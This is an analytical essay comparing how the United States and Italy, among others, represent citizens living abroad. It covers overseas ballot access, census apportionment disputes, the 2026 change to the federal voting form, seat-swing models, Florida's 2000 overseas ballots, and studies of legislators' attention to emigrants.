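About 336,500 U.S. citizens abroad requested a ballot in 2024, or 15% of those old enough to vote. Nearly three-quarters of them cast a ballot that officials recorded. Most non-voters therefore never requested a ballot. Under Italy's system they would still have received one, though those with no interest in voting would not have used it.

Voters abroad most often reported trouble working out how to vote, not knowing which US address to use, and finding the process too complicated, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Report to Congress* on the 2024 election. Addresses cause confusion because the system requires each voter to identify the one place that the law treats as their last domicile, even if they have lived in five American cities or kept a parent's address for the bank after moving out. That place determines their election office,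 their deadlines and the contests on their ballot.

These complaints probably understate the problem. The survey went to people who had requested a ballot, so it missed anyone who gave up before that point.

Unreliable mail is another obstacle, but its effect is hard to isolate. The table combines the program's turnout estimates with the share of survey respondents who considered their local mail less reliable than the US mail.

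| Region | Voting-age US citizens | Turnout in 2024 | Consider local mail less reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 111,000 | 15.3% | 11% |
| Europe | 874,000 | 14.8% | 15% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 24,000 | 13.0% | 75% |
| Southeast Asia | 71,000 | 11.9% | 33% |
| North America | 493,000 | 10.1% | 20% |
| North, Central and South Asia | 29,000 | 10.0% | 28% |
| South and Central America and Caribbean | 169,000 | 6.6% | 54% |
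| Middle East and North Africa | 182,000 | 6.3% | 47% |
| East Asia | 289,000 | 4.7% | 11% |

Americans in East Asia have some of the best mail service and the lowest turnout, while those in sub-Saharan Africa have the worst mail service and vote at an above-average rate. Bad mail service may well stop some people from voting, but interest in American politics must also differ greatly from place to place.

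The Federal Voting Assistance Program tries to separate the effect of obstacles to voting from other causes of low turnout. It compares countries with different mailing times and infrastructure to predict how many Americans abroad would vote if conditions everywhere resembled those at home. It predicts turnout of 31.6%, nearly three times the actual rate and equivalent to about 460,000 more votes. The remaining 44-point gap with domestic turnout comes from other factors, including motivation. The program concedes that the method may misattribute some of the difference, for example where people who once failed to get a ballot have lost the habit of voting. The estimate is still good evidence that easier voting would raise turnout substantially, but that most Americans abroad probably still wouldn't vote.

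Some overseas voters can already receive and return ballots electronically, and ballot requesters in countries with difficult mail were more likely to do so. But many requesters still got their ballots by post, and only a minority of voters who could return a ballot electronically did. The program suspects that some voters do not know about these options.

### Votes without seats

The woman in Madrid can vote in Buffalo's House elections, but she does not count toward the number of House seats New York gets. Each state's share of the 435 seats depends on its population in the census, which is taken every ten years and leaves out private citizens who live abroad.

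The Census Bureau has treated federal employees abroad differently from other Americans overseas. In 1970, and in every census since 1990, it added soldiers and other federal employees stationed abroad, with the dependants living with them, to the populations of their home states. In 1990 this moved a House seat from Massachusetts to Washington state, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The Bureau counts these people only towards the state's total and does not place them in any district.

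Utah challenged the distinction after the 2000 census, when it missed a fourth House seat by 857 people. The last of the 435 seats went to North Carolina, which has large military bases. The Bureau had credited North Carolina with 18,360 people abroad and Utah with 3,545. It had not counted the roughly 11,000 Utahns who were overseas as missionaries for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

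The apportionment formula divides a state's population by the square root of *n*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of the seat the state is competing for, and gives the next seat to the state with the highest result. North Carolina was competing for its 13th seat, so its divisor was the square root of 156, or about 12.49. Utah was competing for its fourth, so its divisor was the square root of 12, or about 3.46.

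| Who counts | North Carolina, 13th seat | Utah, 4th seat | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and federal personnel abroad (the actual rule) | 645,931 | 645,684 | North Carolina |
| Residents only | 644,461 | 644,660 | Utah |

Utah would also have won the seat if the Bureau had counted the missionaries along with the federal personnel. North Carolina won it only under the rule the Bureau used, which counted the federal personnel but not the missionaries.

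Utah asked a federal court to order the Bureau either to count the missionaries or to leave out everyone abroad. It argued that missionaries, like soldiers, are away for a limited time and mean to come home. The court rejected the claim in 2001, and the Supreme Court affirmed without a full opinion. Utah then separately challenged the way the Bureau filled in missing data on households in the United States, and lost in *Utah v. Evans* (2002).

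Utah was right that a missionary in Brazil may have closer ties to Utah than a career soldier has to the home state listed in an old personnel file. Its first remedy was harder to defend, because counting missionaries but not students, engineers or retired people abroad would have replaced one partial count with another and favoured Utah. Leaving out everyone abroad would at least have treated them all alike.

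Counting every American abroad would be the other consistent rule, but the government does not know how to do it. In 2004 the Census Bureau ran a trial count in France, Kuwait and Mexico and received only about 5,400 completed questionnaires. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the cost at roughly $1,450 each and advised against continuing. The modelled figure of 3.3 million is unlikely to be acceptable instead, because the Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal law forbids statistical sampling for apportioning House seats.

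Italy has a rough count of its citizens abroad but gives them a fixed number of seats regardless of that count. The United States allocates House seats by population, but its citizens abroad cannot be reliably counted.

### The old address decides which votes a person has

Americans abroad vote as if they still lived at their last US address, so citizens living in the same foreign city can have different voting rights. Someone who moves to Madrid from Buffalo votes for president, two senators and a representative. Someone from Washington, D.C., votes for president and a delegate who cannot cast final votes in the House, but not for a senator. Someone whose last home was in Puerto Rico, a US territory, can vote only for its resident commissioner, a non-voting member of Congress.

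UOCAVA requires New York to send absentee ballots to former residents who move to a foreign country such as Spain, but not to those who move to Puerto Rico, which the act treats as part of the United States. Xavier Romeu moved from New York to Puerto Rico in 1999 and asked for a New York absentee ballot for the 2000 presidential election, but officials refused. He could not vote for president in Puerto Rico either, because its residents do not take part in presidential elections.

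Romeu argued that this denied him equal protection. In *Romeu v. Cohen* (2001), the federal appeals court for New York ruled against him for two main reasons. A citizen who leaves the country might have no vote in any American election, whereas one who moves to Puerto Rico can vote for its governor, legislature and resident commissioner. Letting former New Yorkers on the island vote for president would also divide its residents into those who had once lived in a state and those who had not.

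Under the first reason, Romeu is like someone who moves from New York to Ohio and exchanges one set of votes for another. But the person who moves to Ohio still votes for president, which was the vote Romeu wanted. The second reason is stronger for Puerto Rico, but UOCAVA creates the same division in Madrid, where the former New Yorker votes for president and the former resident of San Juan does not. The act also treats some territories differently from others. Its definition of the United States omits the Northern Mariana Islands, so a New Yorker who moves there counts as overseas and keeps the presidential vote.

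### Citizens who never had an American address

UOCAVA defines an overseas voter by the last place the person lived "before leaving" the United States. A child born in Munich to American parents may be a US citizen but never have lived in the United States. UOCAVA does not clearly cover such people when they grow up, so whether they can vote depends on the states.

In 38 states and the District of Columbia, at least some U.S. citizens who have never lived in the country can vote, normally through a parent's former address. About 11,500 did so in 2016, according to *Trump administration's quiet move makes it harder for some US citizens abroad* (Riccardi, 2026). That would be about one in every 18 votes from overseas civilians that year, based on the Federal Voting Assistance Program's figures. The remaining 12 states don't let such citizens vote, so if two of them grew up in Munich, the child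 of a Nebraskan could vote for Congress but the child of someone from one of those 12 states could not.

Nebraska, for example, lets US citizens of voting age who live abroad and have never resided in the United States register to vote if they have a parent registered to vote in Nebraska and are not registered in another state. In 2005 the official in charge of the state's elections said the law was for the children of missionaries, soldiers and civilian contractors. Hausmann reports that 116 people had registered under it as of April 2026, and that six voted in that year's primary.

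The Republican National Committee has sued over such laws in at least eight states. It argues that state constitutions reserve the vote for residents, and that a person who has never lived in a state cannot be a resident of it. Its spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, told NPR (2025) that letting such people register "dilutes the voting power of lawful Arizona voters". According to the Democratic complaint quoted in *Trump admin quietly changed overseas voter form at 11th hour* (Hutzler, 2026), the committee has also alleged in its suits that these voters overwhelmingly favour Democrats.

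Courts have mostly rejected these challenges. Republicans won in North Carolina, but a Michigan judge rejected a similar case, and on 16 October 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court upheld that state's law by six votes to one. The majority considered a hypothetical "Joe", born in South America to missionary parents, and found that he met every condition the legislature had set. The dissenting judge objected that one of the voters who brought the case had no standing to sue.

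Dilution is a weak argument in Nebraska, where these voters are so rare that the committee's own lawyer called them an "albino unicorn". Every eligible voter dilutes the votes of the others, so the argument also assumes that these voters should not be eligible, which is the point in dispute. Bauböck's argument that people born abroad should not vote until they have lived in the country is a better case against these laws. Joe is a difficult example for that view because his parents may take him home next year, and their ties to Nebraska may be stronger than those of a retired person who left 40 years ago and whose vote federal law protects.

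### The box that disappeared from the form

From 2013, the Federal Post Card Application included a box for US citizens abroad who have never lived in the United States. The Defense Department removed it in August 2026. Applicants outside the armed forces and their families can now say only that they intend to return or that their return is uncertain.

The department gave its reasons in a letter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal forms. It argued that people who have never resided in the United States are not among the voters UOCAVA defines and so "may not be able to use" the form or the back-up ballot, and that the box might confuse them about their eligibility. The department called the changes minor. Democracy Docket reports that it asked for emergency approval because fewer than 90 days remained before the election, too few for the usual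 procedure.

On 1 October the Democratic National Committee (DNC) sued in federal court in Washington, D.C. It argues that the department invented an emergency to avoid giving the public notice, and so broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. In its complaint, summarised in a press release (DNC, 2026), the committee calls the change an attempt "to fence out these voters" for the benefit of the Republican Party. The court does not appear to have ruled before the November election.

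The department's reading of UOCAVA is reasonable, since the definition assumes that the voter once lived in the country. Its case for an emergency is much weaker, because the box had been on the form for 13 years and federal election dates are known well in advance. Removing the box also doesn't reduce confusion for people whom state law allows to vote. Susan Dzieduszycka-Suinat, who runs the U.S. Vote Foundation, has a 28-year-old daughter who has never lived in the United States and votes regularly. Riccardi notes that such voters could tick one of the other boxes. But those boxes refer to returning to the United States, which someone who has never lived there cannot do, so ticking one could mean signing a false statement under penalty of perjury.

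Voters already registered were still due to receive ballots for November, so the change mainly affects new applicants. It may also deter people who could have applied through a state's own form but rely on the federal one to judge whether they are eligible.

Both sides are motivated partly by party advantage. UOCAVA protects both soldiers and civilians, and Republicans began to target it as civilians abroad, who lean Democratic, began to cast more votes than the more Republican military. This was also the administration's second attempt to change the same form. A March 2025 executive order would have required people who used the form to document their citizenship, but a federal court permanently blocked that provision on 30 January 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Second Order on Summary Judgment* (2026).

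American voters abroad depend on state law for their eligibility and on federal officials for the form they use, and either can change without the agreement of their members of Congress. The American dispute began when a department deleted one line from the form. By contrast, redrawing Italy's overseas divisions took an act of parliament, and the opposition could at least force votes on it.

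## How much influence each design gives

A group's influence can be measured by the weight of its votes, by whether those votes change who wins a seat, and by whether its own representatives' votes change what the chamber decides. Vote weight, the number of seats divided by the number of people who share them, is the easiest to calculate. A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an American in Madrid who used to live in Buffalo has a vote that counts as much as those of her old neighbours, while an Italian in Madrid has a vote with about a fifth of the weight of one cast in Italy but helps elect deputies whose only voters are Italians abroad.

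### Vote weight and turnout in eight countries

Countries that reserve seats for citizens abroad give their votes very different weights. *Comparing the Election Systems for Overseas Constituency Representatives in Multiple Countries* (2024), a study from Kyoto University, covers Cape Verde, Croatia, Ecuador, France, Italy, Peru, Romania and Tunisia. On average, citizens abroad make up 4.9% of these countries' voters and have 2.9% of the seats. The table shows the study's figures for four of the eight countries. The fourth column is seat share divided by voter share.

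| Country | Share of voters who live abroad | Share of seats | Seats relative to voters | Turnout abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 1.57% | 7.28% | 4.6 | 99.92% |
| Romania | 0.64% | 1.28% | 2.0 | 94.46% |
| Tunisia | 8.02% | 8.04% | 1.0 | 15.52% |
| Italy | 8.34% | 1.9% | 0.2 | 29.84% |

The study suggests that giving votes more weight raises turnout, because people have more reason to vote when each ballot is more likely to matter. Ecuador also fits this pattern, since votes cast abroad carry more weight than votes cast at home and turnout abroad is above average.

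The explanation is doubtful, because both figures depend on how officials count voters abroad. Vote weight is seats divided by voters, and turnout is ballots divided by voters. If the rolls include only people who register for an election or turn up at a polling station, the number of voters is small, and weight and turnout both look high even if weight has no effect on whether people vote. Turnout of 99.92% in a country without compulsory voting almost certainly comes from rolls of this kind. Italy's rolls include every adult citizen in its registry of residents abroad, which lowers both figures.

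The Croatian seat share also looks wrong. Croatia reserves three of its 151 seats for citizens abroad, or 2%. The study's 7.28% corresponds to 11 seats, apparently because it includes eight that Croatia sets aside for national minorities. The study also gives the same home turnout, 72.94%, for Croatia and Italy. It is more useful for showing that countries differ in how much weight they give votes from abroad than for explaining why people abroad vote.

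### How many seats scattered votes can swing

Under assimilated representation, a vote from abroad has the same weight as a local one, so vote weight is a poor measure of what the group as a whole can achieve. As a simple model, suppose two parties compete in *N* single-seat districts and the group casts a share *a* of the vote in each. The group's net lean, *d*, is the share of its members who support one party minus the share who support the other, so a 60–40 split gives *d* = 0.2.

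The group then shifts the margin in every district by *a* × *d*. This changes the winner only where the group's preferred party would otherwise have lost by less than that amount. If *g* is the density of seats near a zero margin, the number of seats the group swings is about

*N* × *g* × *a* × *d*.

The value of *g* has to be an assumption because it changes from election to election. Suppose 1% of seats fall within each percentage point of margin near zero, which makes *g* equal to 1. In the US House, about 44 of the 435 seats would have margins under five points. If close seats are twice as common, every result doubles. The model also assumes that nobody else votes differently because of the group.

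About 2.2 million voting-age US citizens lived abroad in 2024, and about 11% of them voted, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program. That is about 242,000 votes, or 556 per district if divided evenly among the 435 House districts. If those votes split 60–40, the preferred party gains a net of about 111 votes per district, which shifts the margin by about 0.03 of a percentage point in a district with 350,000 other votes. Across the House, this changes the outcome in 0.14 seats per election on average, or one seat in about seven such elections.

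| Assumptions | Overseas votes per district | Net votes per district | Seats swung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% turnout, 60–40 split | 556 | 111 | 0.14 |
| 31.6% turnout, 60–40 split | 1,598 | 320 | 0.4 |
| Full turnout, 60–40 split | 5,057 | 1,011 | 1.2 |
| 11% turnout, everyone supports one party | 556 | 556 | 0.7 |
| 11% turnout, 60–40 split, all votes in the 44 closest districts | 5,500 | 1,100 | 1.4 |

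If voting from abroad were as easy as voting at home, the program predicts that turnout would be 31.6%, which would still swing less than half a seat. Full turnout, which no democracy achieves without compulsory voting, would swing slightly more than one seat.

Agreement within the group matters as much as turnout, because a group that splits evenly has no net effect on the result, however many of its members vote. Location can matter more than either. Moving the 2024 overseas votes into the closest districts would multiply their effect by ten, while moving them into safe seats would reduce it to zero. Americans abroad cannot choose their district, because their last US address determines it. But a government that assigns overseas votes to districts itself, as Belarus has done, could place them where they would have the most or least effect.

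### Holding a seat and swinging one

If the House gave Americans abroad seats in proportion to population, the 3.3 million of them would get about four, since each district had about 761,000 residents at the 2020 census. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.14, because it counts members the group would elect by itself rather than contests whose winner it changes.

If Americans abroad had a reserved seat, their member would sit in the House regardless of the result in Buffalo or any other district. She could introduce bills on the taxation of foreign income, and she would lose her seat if voters abroad turned against her. If Americans abroad voted in Buffalo instead, they might give a candidate there her 100-vote margin. But she would owe her seat equally to any other group in the district that gave her 100 votes, and she may never find out that ballots from abroad made the difference.

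Swinging a seat, however, shifts the balance between the parties by two seats, because one party loses the seat and the other gains it. If four reserved seats followed a 60–40 split exactly, the preferred party would gain a lead of 0.8 seats. At full turnout, the same voters would swing 1.2 seats in their home districts, moving the balance by about 2.5. Overseas Americans who mainly want to change which party controls the House might do better under assimilated representation, but only if far more of them voted. At 2024 turnout, they would move the balance by less than 0.3 seats.

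Members in reserved seats also change outcomes only when the chamber is closely divided. A united bloc of *s* members decides a vote when the other members split by fewer than *s*. Six senators, for example, decide a vote when the margin among the rest is five or less. If every margin from 0 to 99 were equally likely, that would happen in six votes out of 100. If the six split four to two, they add only two net votes to one side and would decide about two votes in 100. Disagreement within a group weakens it under either design, though a group with reserved seats still has members to speak for it.

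### Italy's overseas votes in home districts

The same model can show what effect Italy's overseas votes would have had if they had been counted in domestic constituencies. In the 2006 election, Romano Prodi's centre-left coalition won about 459,000 of the 975,414 overseas votes for the Chamber, and Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition won about 370,000, according to Newell (2006), *The Italian General Election of 2006 and the Social Construction of Reality*.

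If Italy had abolished its 12 overseas seats, elected the other 618 deputies from single-member districts, and divided the overseas votes evenly among those districts, each would have received 1,578 votes from abroad, with a net gain of 145 for the centre-left. Residents cast only about 62,000 votes per district, so this would have shifted the margin by 0.23 points, seven times as much as in the American case. If *g* is again 1, the overseas votes would have swung about 1.4 seats and moved the balance between the coalitions by 2.8.

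Of the 12 overseas deputies actually elected, seven were from the centre-left and four from the centre-right, a lead of three. The two designs produce almost the same balance between the parties. The large difference is that 12 deputies owed their seats entirely to voters abroad, whereas under assimilated representation none would have.

In 2006 Italy guaranteed 340 deputies to the coalition with the most votes at home, rather than using single-member districts. The centre-left came first by 24,755 votes. If votes from abroad had counted towards this total, the centre-left's overseas lead of about 89,500 would have widened its margin. An overseas lead of the same size for Berlusconi's centre-right coalition would have reversed the result and given it 340 deputies instead of 277.

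Assimilated votes can thus have far more influence where a small national margin decides a large block of seats. Italy's 2026 law also creates such a block through its seat bonus, but overseas votes do not count towards the bonus.

### Concentrating a group or spreading it out

American states face a similar choice when they draw congressional districts. They can create districts with a Black majority, which are likely to elect Black members, or spread Black voters across more districts, where they may help elect sympathetic members of any race. Cameron, Epstein and O'Halloran (1996), in *Do Majority-Minority Districts Maximize Substantive Black Representation in Congress?*, tried to calculate which distribution of Black voters produces the most votes in Congress for laws they favour.

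They began by scoring each member of the 1993–94 House from 0 to 100 on 14 votes that a civil rights coalition considered important. Black Democrats averaged 99, and other Democrats outside the South averaged 90. Non-Black Democrats in the South averaged between 62 and 71, depending on whether their district was under federal supervision for past discrimination. Republicans averaged 35 in the Northeast and 19 elsewhere.

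Within each of these groups, the share of Black residents in a district made little difference to how its member voted. The exception was Northeastern Republicans, whose estimated score rose from 27 to 50 as the Black share of the voting-age population went from 4% to 8%. Otherwise, Black voters affected Congress mainly by changing which candidates won.

Cameron and colleagues next estimated how likely a district was to elect a Black Democrat, another Democrat or a Republican, depending on the Black share of its population. In the South, a Black Democrat had an even chance of winning once Black residents made up about 40% of the voting-age population. The figure was 28% in the Northeast and 47% in the rest of the country. They then weighted each type of member's expected score by that type's chance of winning to get an expected score for every possible district. Finally, they used a computer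 search to find the division of a state's Black voters among districts that gave its members the highest average score.

Outside the South, spreading Black voters as evenly as possible worked best, since almost any Democrat there supported civil rights laws. In the South, the best division created as many districts as possible that were about 47% Black and spread the remaining Black voters among the others. For a southern state with five districts and a voting-age population that is 15% Black, the highest expected score came from one district that was 47% Black and four that were 7% Black. To maximise the chance of electing Black members, the state would instead put all its Black voters into one district, making it 75% Black.

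The choice had large effects. The gap between the best and worst divisions averaged 13 points across the country and reached 23 in Mississippi.

Lublin (1999) agreed in his reply, *Racial Redistricting and African-American Representation*, that states must trade the number of Black members against support for civil rights laws, but argued that the trade-off was larger in the South than in the North. He also argued that districts drawn on racial lines were still vital for electing Black members. In his view, Cameron and colleagues were wrong to ignore Latino voters, who often helped Black candidates win districts without a Black majority. He added that concentrating Black voters indirectly raises the Republican share of votes and seats, an effect that Cameron and colleagues left out of their calculation.

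Lublin also objects that states had already concentrated Black voters so heavily that the data could not show what happens in mixed districts. The original study partly supports this. Few districts were between 30% and 40% Black, and at 40% the standard error for a southern district's expected score was about 21 points. The advice to aim for 47% in the South is therefore less certain than the precise figure suggests, although the estimate at 47% is more reliable than the one at 40%.

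The results do not transfer directly to emigrants. Spreading Black voters across districts works because they strongly favour one party and are numerous enough to decide many districts. If they are moved out of a district where they make up 20% of voters, a sympathetic member can lose the seat. By the figures above, removing overseas Americans from their home districts would reduce their preferred party's total in the House by only about 0.14 seats. A group this small and scattered would therefore lose very little by being concentrated, and could gain members of its own.

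### The Italian Senate in 2006

Italy's 2006 Senate election shows how much a few reserved seats can matter. Newell's results for the individual parties add up to the following totals.

| Senators elected | Centre-left | Centre-right | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Italy | 154 | 155 | 0 | 309 |
| Abroad | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 158 | 156 | 1 | 315 |

The centre-right led by one seat at home, but the overseas constituency gave the centre-left a two-seat lead overall. The centre-left received fewer votes, trailing by 217,817 at home and by 124,273 with votes from abroad included.

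Assimilated representation would probably have left the centre-right ahead. The Senate's rules gave extra seats in a region to the coalition that came first there. The centre-left led by 93,544 votes abroad, which would have improved its margin by about 0.26 points if spread evenly across the country. Newell identifies Piedmont and Lazio as regions that the centre-right won narrowly, by 1.0 and 1.1 points. The overseas votes would have had to be about four times as concentrated there to change either result. This assumes the parties would have run the same campaigns, and Newell warns against relying on such counterfactuals. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the design determined which coalition had more elected senators.

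Even then, the centre-left lacked a majority. The Senate also had seven members for life, which raised the number needed for a majority to 162, as IPS reported. Luigi Pallaro, an independent elected by Italians in South America, promised to support Prodi, which gave the government five of the six overseas senators.

Prodi's government lost a Senate vote in February 2007 but won a confidence vote a week later by 162 to 157, with the help of four life senators. Pallaro also helped, according to The Irish Times' *Prodi wins key Senate vote to return him to office*, and l'Unità (2007) described foreign minister Massimo D'Alema's relief once Pallaro had voted. The government would have lost if three supporters had changed sides. In December it won another confidence vote by 160 to 158, according to The Financial Express' *Prodi narrowly wins Italy Senate confidence vote* (2007). That vote would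 have been tied if one supporter had changed sides.

The overseas senators could therefore bring down the government, but so could the life senators and several small parties. The same voters also elected 12 deputies to the Chamber in that election, but those deputies had no such power because the centre-left had 63 more deputies than its rival before the overseas seats were added.

### Florida in 2000

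Votes from abroad decided the 2000 US presidential election, even though no seats are reserved for overseas voters. *Did Illegal Overseas Absentee Ballots Decide the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* (Imai and King, 2004) gives the official count for Florida, the state that determined the outcome. Al Gore led George W. Bush by 202 votes (2,911,417 to 2,911,215) among ballots that had arrived by election day. Overseas ballots that arrived later favored Bush by 739 votes (1,575 to 836), giving him a final margin of 537.

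Another 79 late ballots went to other candidates, bringing the total to 2,490. (Imai and King print 2,480 in one place, but their figures add up to 2,490.) These ballots made up about 0.04% of the vote and shifted the margin by slightly more than 0.01 of a point. With *g* at 1, a shift that small would change the winner in only about one contest in 8,000. The model describes what happens on average, and Florida's result, which decided the presidency, was extremely rare.

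The late ballots are a poor guide to how American civilians abroad vote, because many came from soldiers and because overseas ballots that arrived on time are part of the election-day totals.

In a six-month investigation, The New York Times found that officials had accepted 680 of the late ballots in violation of Florida law. About half had late, illegible or missing postmarks. Others had American postmarks, or came from people who had not registered, signed the envelope or requested a ballot.

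Nobody could check whom those 680 people had voted for, because officials had separated the ballots from their envelopes. Imai and King first used each county's totals to work out how many of the flawed ballots could have been for each candidate. In one county, for instance, the only overseas ballot was flawed and was for Bush. Adding up these limits, they found that without the flawed ballots the result could have been anything from a Gore victory by 126 votes to a Bush victory by 936. Gore would have won only if about 90% of the flawed ballots had been for Bush. According to CBS News, King's best estimate was that Bush would still have won, by 245 votes. So although the late overseas ballots as a whole changed the result, the flawed ones alone probably did not.

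Imai and King also found that officials were more likely to accept flawed ballots in counties where Bush's strategists expected overseas voters to support him. Republican lawyers argued in Escambia and Santa Rosa counties that every soldier's vote should count, whatever the rules on postmarks, but argued in Democratic counties for applying the rules strictly. Under assimilated representation, a voter's influence can depend on how local officials treat the ballot. The voters abroad who put Bush ahead also gained no member of Congress of their own, while the Italians abroad who gave Prodi his lead in the Senate had six senators they could take their concerns to.

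## What legislators do for voters abroad under each design

A group can elect its own members, or decide the result in several districts, and still get little from the legislature. Political scientists use the term "substantive representation" for what representatives do for a group, as distinct from whether they belong to it.

Jane Mansbridge, an American political theorist, argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that whether a group gains from having its own members in a legislature depends on the circumstances. People who mistrust outsiders speak more openly to a representative from their own group. When an issue is so new that parties have taken no position on it, a legislator who has lived with the problem is more likely to notice when it comes up. Where a group was long considered unfit to govern, having its members in the legislature counters that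 belief and makes the legislature more legitimate in the group's eyes. Mansbridge also saw drawbacks, including the risk of hardening the lines between groups, and preferred flexible arrangements to permanent seats.

For emigrants, the argument about new issues is the strongest. A member of Congress from Ohio has probably never had to think about how American tax law treats a Canadian savings account. The argument from past exclusion is much weaker, because although many countries denied emigrants the vote, few thought them unfit to govern.

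Mala Htun, a political scientist, compared reserved seats with candidate quotas in *Is Gender like Ethnicity?* (2004). Women belong to every party, so a quota that makes parties nominate them suits them. Reserved seats suit groups whose boundaries match party lines, as those of some ethnic groups do, because these groups can use the seats to send their own parties to parliament. By this test emigrants look more like women. In 2022 Italians abroad gave seven of their eight seats in the Chamber to national parties or coalitions and one to a party of emigrants. But a quota doesn't change who votes, so an emigrant whom a party placed on its list in Milan would owe the seat to voters in Milan.

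The opposite fear is that a separate seat lets other legislators ignore the group. When Italy debated its overseas seats, critics, mostly on the centre-left, warned of "ghetto districts" whose members would have a narrow mandate and little influence (Østergaard-Nielsen and Camatarri, 2020, *Styles of representation in constituencies in the homeland and abroad*). The geographer Michael Collyer argues that states also use such seats to limit the effect of emigrants' votes. The legal scholar Peter Spiro thinks separate seats serve a diaspora better, and would accept fewer seats per person for a very large diaspora. *Extension of Voting Rights to Emigrants* (Fliess and Østergaard-Nielsen, 2021) summarises Collyer's and Spiro's positions.

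### Questions and bills in four parliaments

In *Making the absent present*, Østergaard-Nielsen and Ciornei (2017) searched the records of four parliaments for questions and bills about emigrants between 1997 and 2013. Spain counts emigrants' votes in home constituencies, while Italy reserves seats for them in both houses. France had reserved seats only in its Senate until 2012, and Romania introduced them in 2008. The researchers treated each party in each chamber in each term as one case, for a total of 173 cases.

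Where emigrants had reserved seats, a party asked roughly seven times as many questions and introduced roughly five times as many bills about them. This comparison allows for the party's size, its share of the emigrant vote, whether it was in government, and differences between countries, chambers and terms.

The sevenfold figure depends on fewer comparisons than it seems to. The model gives each country its own baseline, so comparing Italy, which had reserved seats throughout, with Spain, which never did, adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate comes from France, where only one chamber had reserved seats, and from Romania, which changed its system. France's 12 overseas senators were exceptionally active.

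Østergaard-Nielsen and Ciornei also give the share of questions that came from overseas members. The table uses that share to calculate how many questions all other members asked in the last term studied in each chamber.

| Chamber | Questions about emigrants | From overseas members | From all other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Congress | 92 | no such seats | 92 |
| Spain, Senate | 33 | no such seats | 33 |
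| France, National Assembly | 81 | no such seats | 81 |
| France, Senate | 438 | 388 | 50 |
| Italy, Chamber | 268 | 182 | 86 |
| Italy, Senate | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| Romania, Chamber | 98 | 23 | 75 |

Other members asked roughly as many questions about emigrants in chambers with reserved seats as in chambers without them. Because chambers differ in size and habits, a better test is to compare Romania's before and after it added reserved seats. Its deputies asked 76 questions about emigrants in the last term before the change. In the next term, the new overseas deputies asked 23 and the other deputies asked 75. The total rose by about 30%, far less than sevenfold, and there is no sign that the other deputies lost interest.

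The fear that other members will leave emigrants to the specialists has more support in France. Senators who did not represent the French abroad asked 142 questions about them in the first term studied, 57 in the second and 50 in the third. In the last two terms, every bill about emigrants in the French Senate came from the 12 senators who represent them. But in Italy, questions from other members increased in both houses. Members may gradually leave a subject to specialists who have held their seats for decades, as the French senators had, but two Italian terms are too few to show whether this will happen there.

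Competition for votes abroad also matters. Østergaard-Nielsen and Ciornei predict that a party in a system with reserved seats will ask 103 questions when the two leading parties abroad are five points apart, but only 36 when they are 25 points apart. Without reserved seats, they predict 11 questions at the five-point gap and 20 at the 25-point gap. A party that might win or lose an overseas seat has a reason to work for it, but a close race among emigrants matters little if their votes are added to larger totals at home.

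None of these counts separates work that helps emigrants from work that harms them, and they include questions about tax evasion by emigrants and proposals to raise consular fees. Many of the French and Italian bills dealt with the overseas vote, including its registration rules and the risk of fraud. In Spain, worry about fraud led to a 2011 law that tightened registration and ended emigrants' vote in local elections. Turnout abroad fell from 32% in 2008 to 5% in 2011. Spanish emigrants had no members of their own to oppose that law, but Italy's overseas members could not stop the redrawing of their own divisions in 2026.

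### Speeches in Ecuador, Colombia and Finland

If a few reserved seats can contain a group, the number of seats should matter. *Contained or represented?* (Palop-García 2018) compared Ecuador, which gave emigrants six of 124 seats, with Colombia, which gave them one or two. The study classified 35,446 speeches using a list of words such as "remittances" and "consular services", and checked the results against a hand-coded sample.

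| Country and term | Overseas members' speeches about emigrants | Other members' speeches about emigrants | Share of all speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, 2009–13 | 75 of 312 (24%) | 50 of 8,292 (0.6%) | 1.5% |
| Ecuador, 2013–17 | 68 of 148 (46%) | 129 of 4,067 (3.2%) | 4.7% |
| Colombia, 2010–14 | 8 of 128 (6%) | 26 of 11,552 (0.2%) | 0.3% |
| Colombia, 2014–18 | 31 of 187 (17%) | 65 of 10,760 (0.6%) | 0.9% |

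Overseas members talk about emigrants far more than their colleagues do. The word list used to measure this may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Palop-García built it from overseas members' interviews and speeches, and other members may describe the same problems in other words.

Palop-García concludes that having an overseas member makes more difference in Ecuador, and that Colombia shows some containment. The first conclusion depends on measuring the gap between overseas members and their colleagues in percentage points, which is larger in Ecuador. As a ratio, an overseas member's speech was 40 times as likely as a colleague's to concern emigrants in Ecuador's first term and 14 times in its second, compared with about 27 times in both Colombian terms. Colombia's two overseas members in 2014–18 also gave about 15 such speeches each, at least as many as Ecuador's overseas members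 did. If Colombia contained its emigrants, it did so by giving them few members rather than by making those members less active.

The rise in speeches by other Ecuadorian members, from 50 to 129, matters more. Overseas members had introduced a Human Mobility Law, which the whole assembly then had to debate, so in this case separate seats brought other members into the discussion. It probably helped that all the overseas members Palop-García studied belonged to the governing party and that President Rafael Correa had made emigrants a national cause, calling them the country's "Fifth Region". Six overseas members from the opposition might have had much less success.

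Overseas members told Palop-García that much of their work was adding emigrants to laws on other subjects. For example, a Colombian member said that if the National Development Plan benefited only Colombians at home, the member would propose an amendment to include those abroad. Counts of speeches miss much of this work and show little of the members' wider role. The same members worked on welfare and foreign affairs, and one was "interested in the future of the country as a whole".

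Palop-García also found that ordinary members whose districts received a large share of the money emigrants sent home were no more likely to speak up for emigrants than those from other districts. This counts against any hope among supporters of assimilated representation that members will learn about emigrants' problems from the families who stayed behind.

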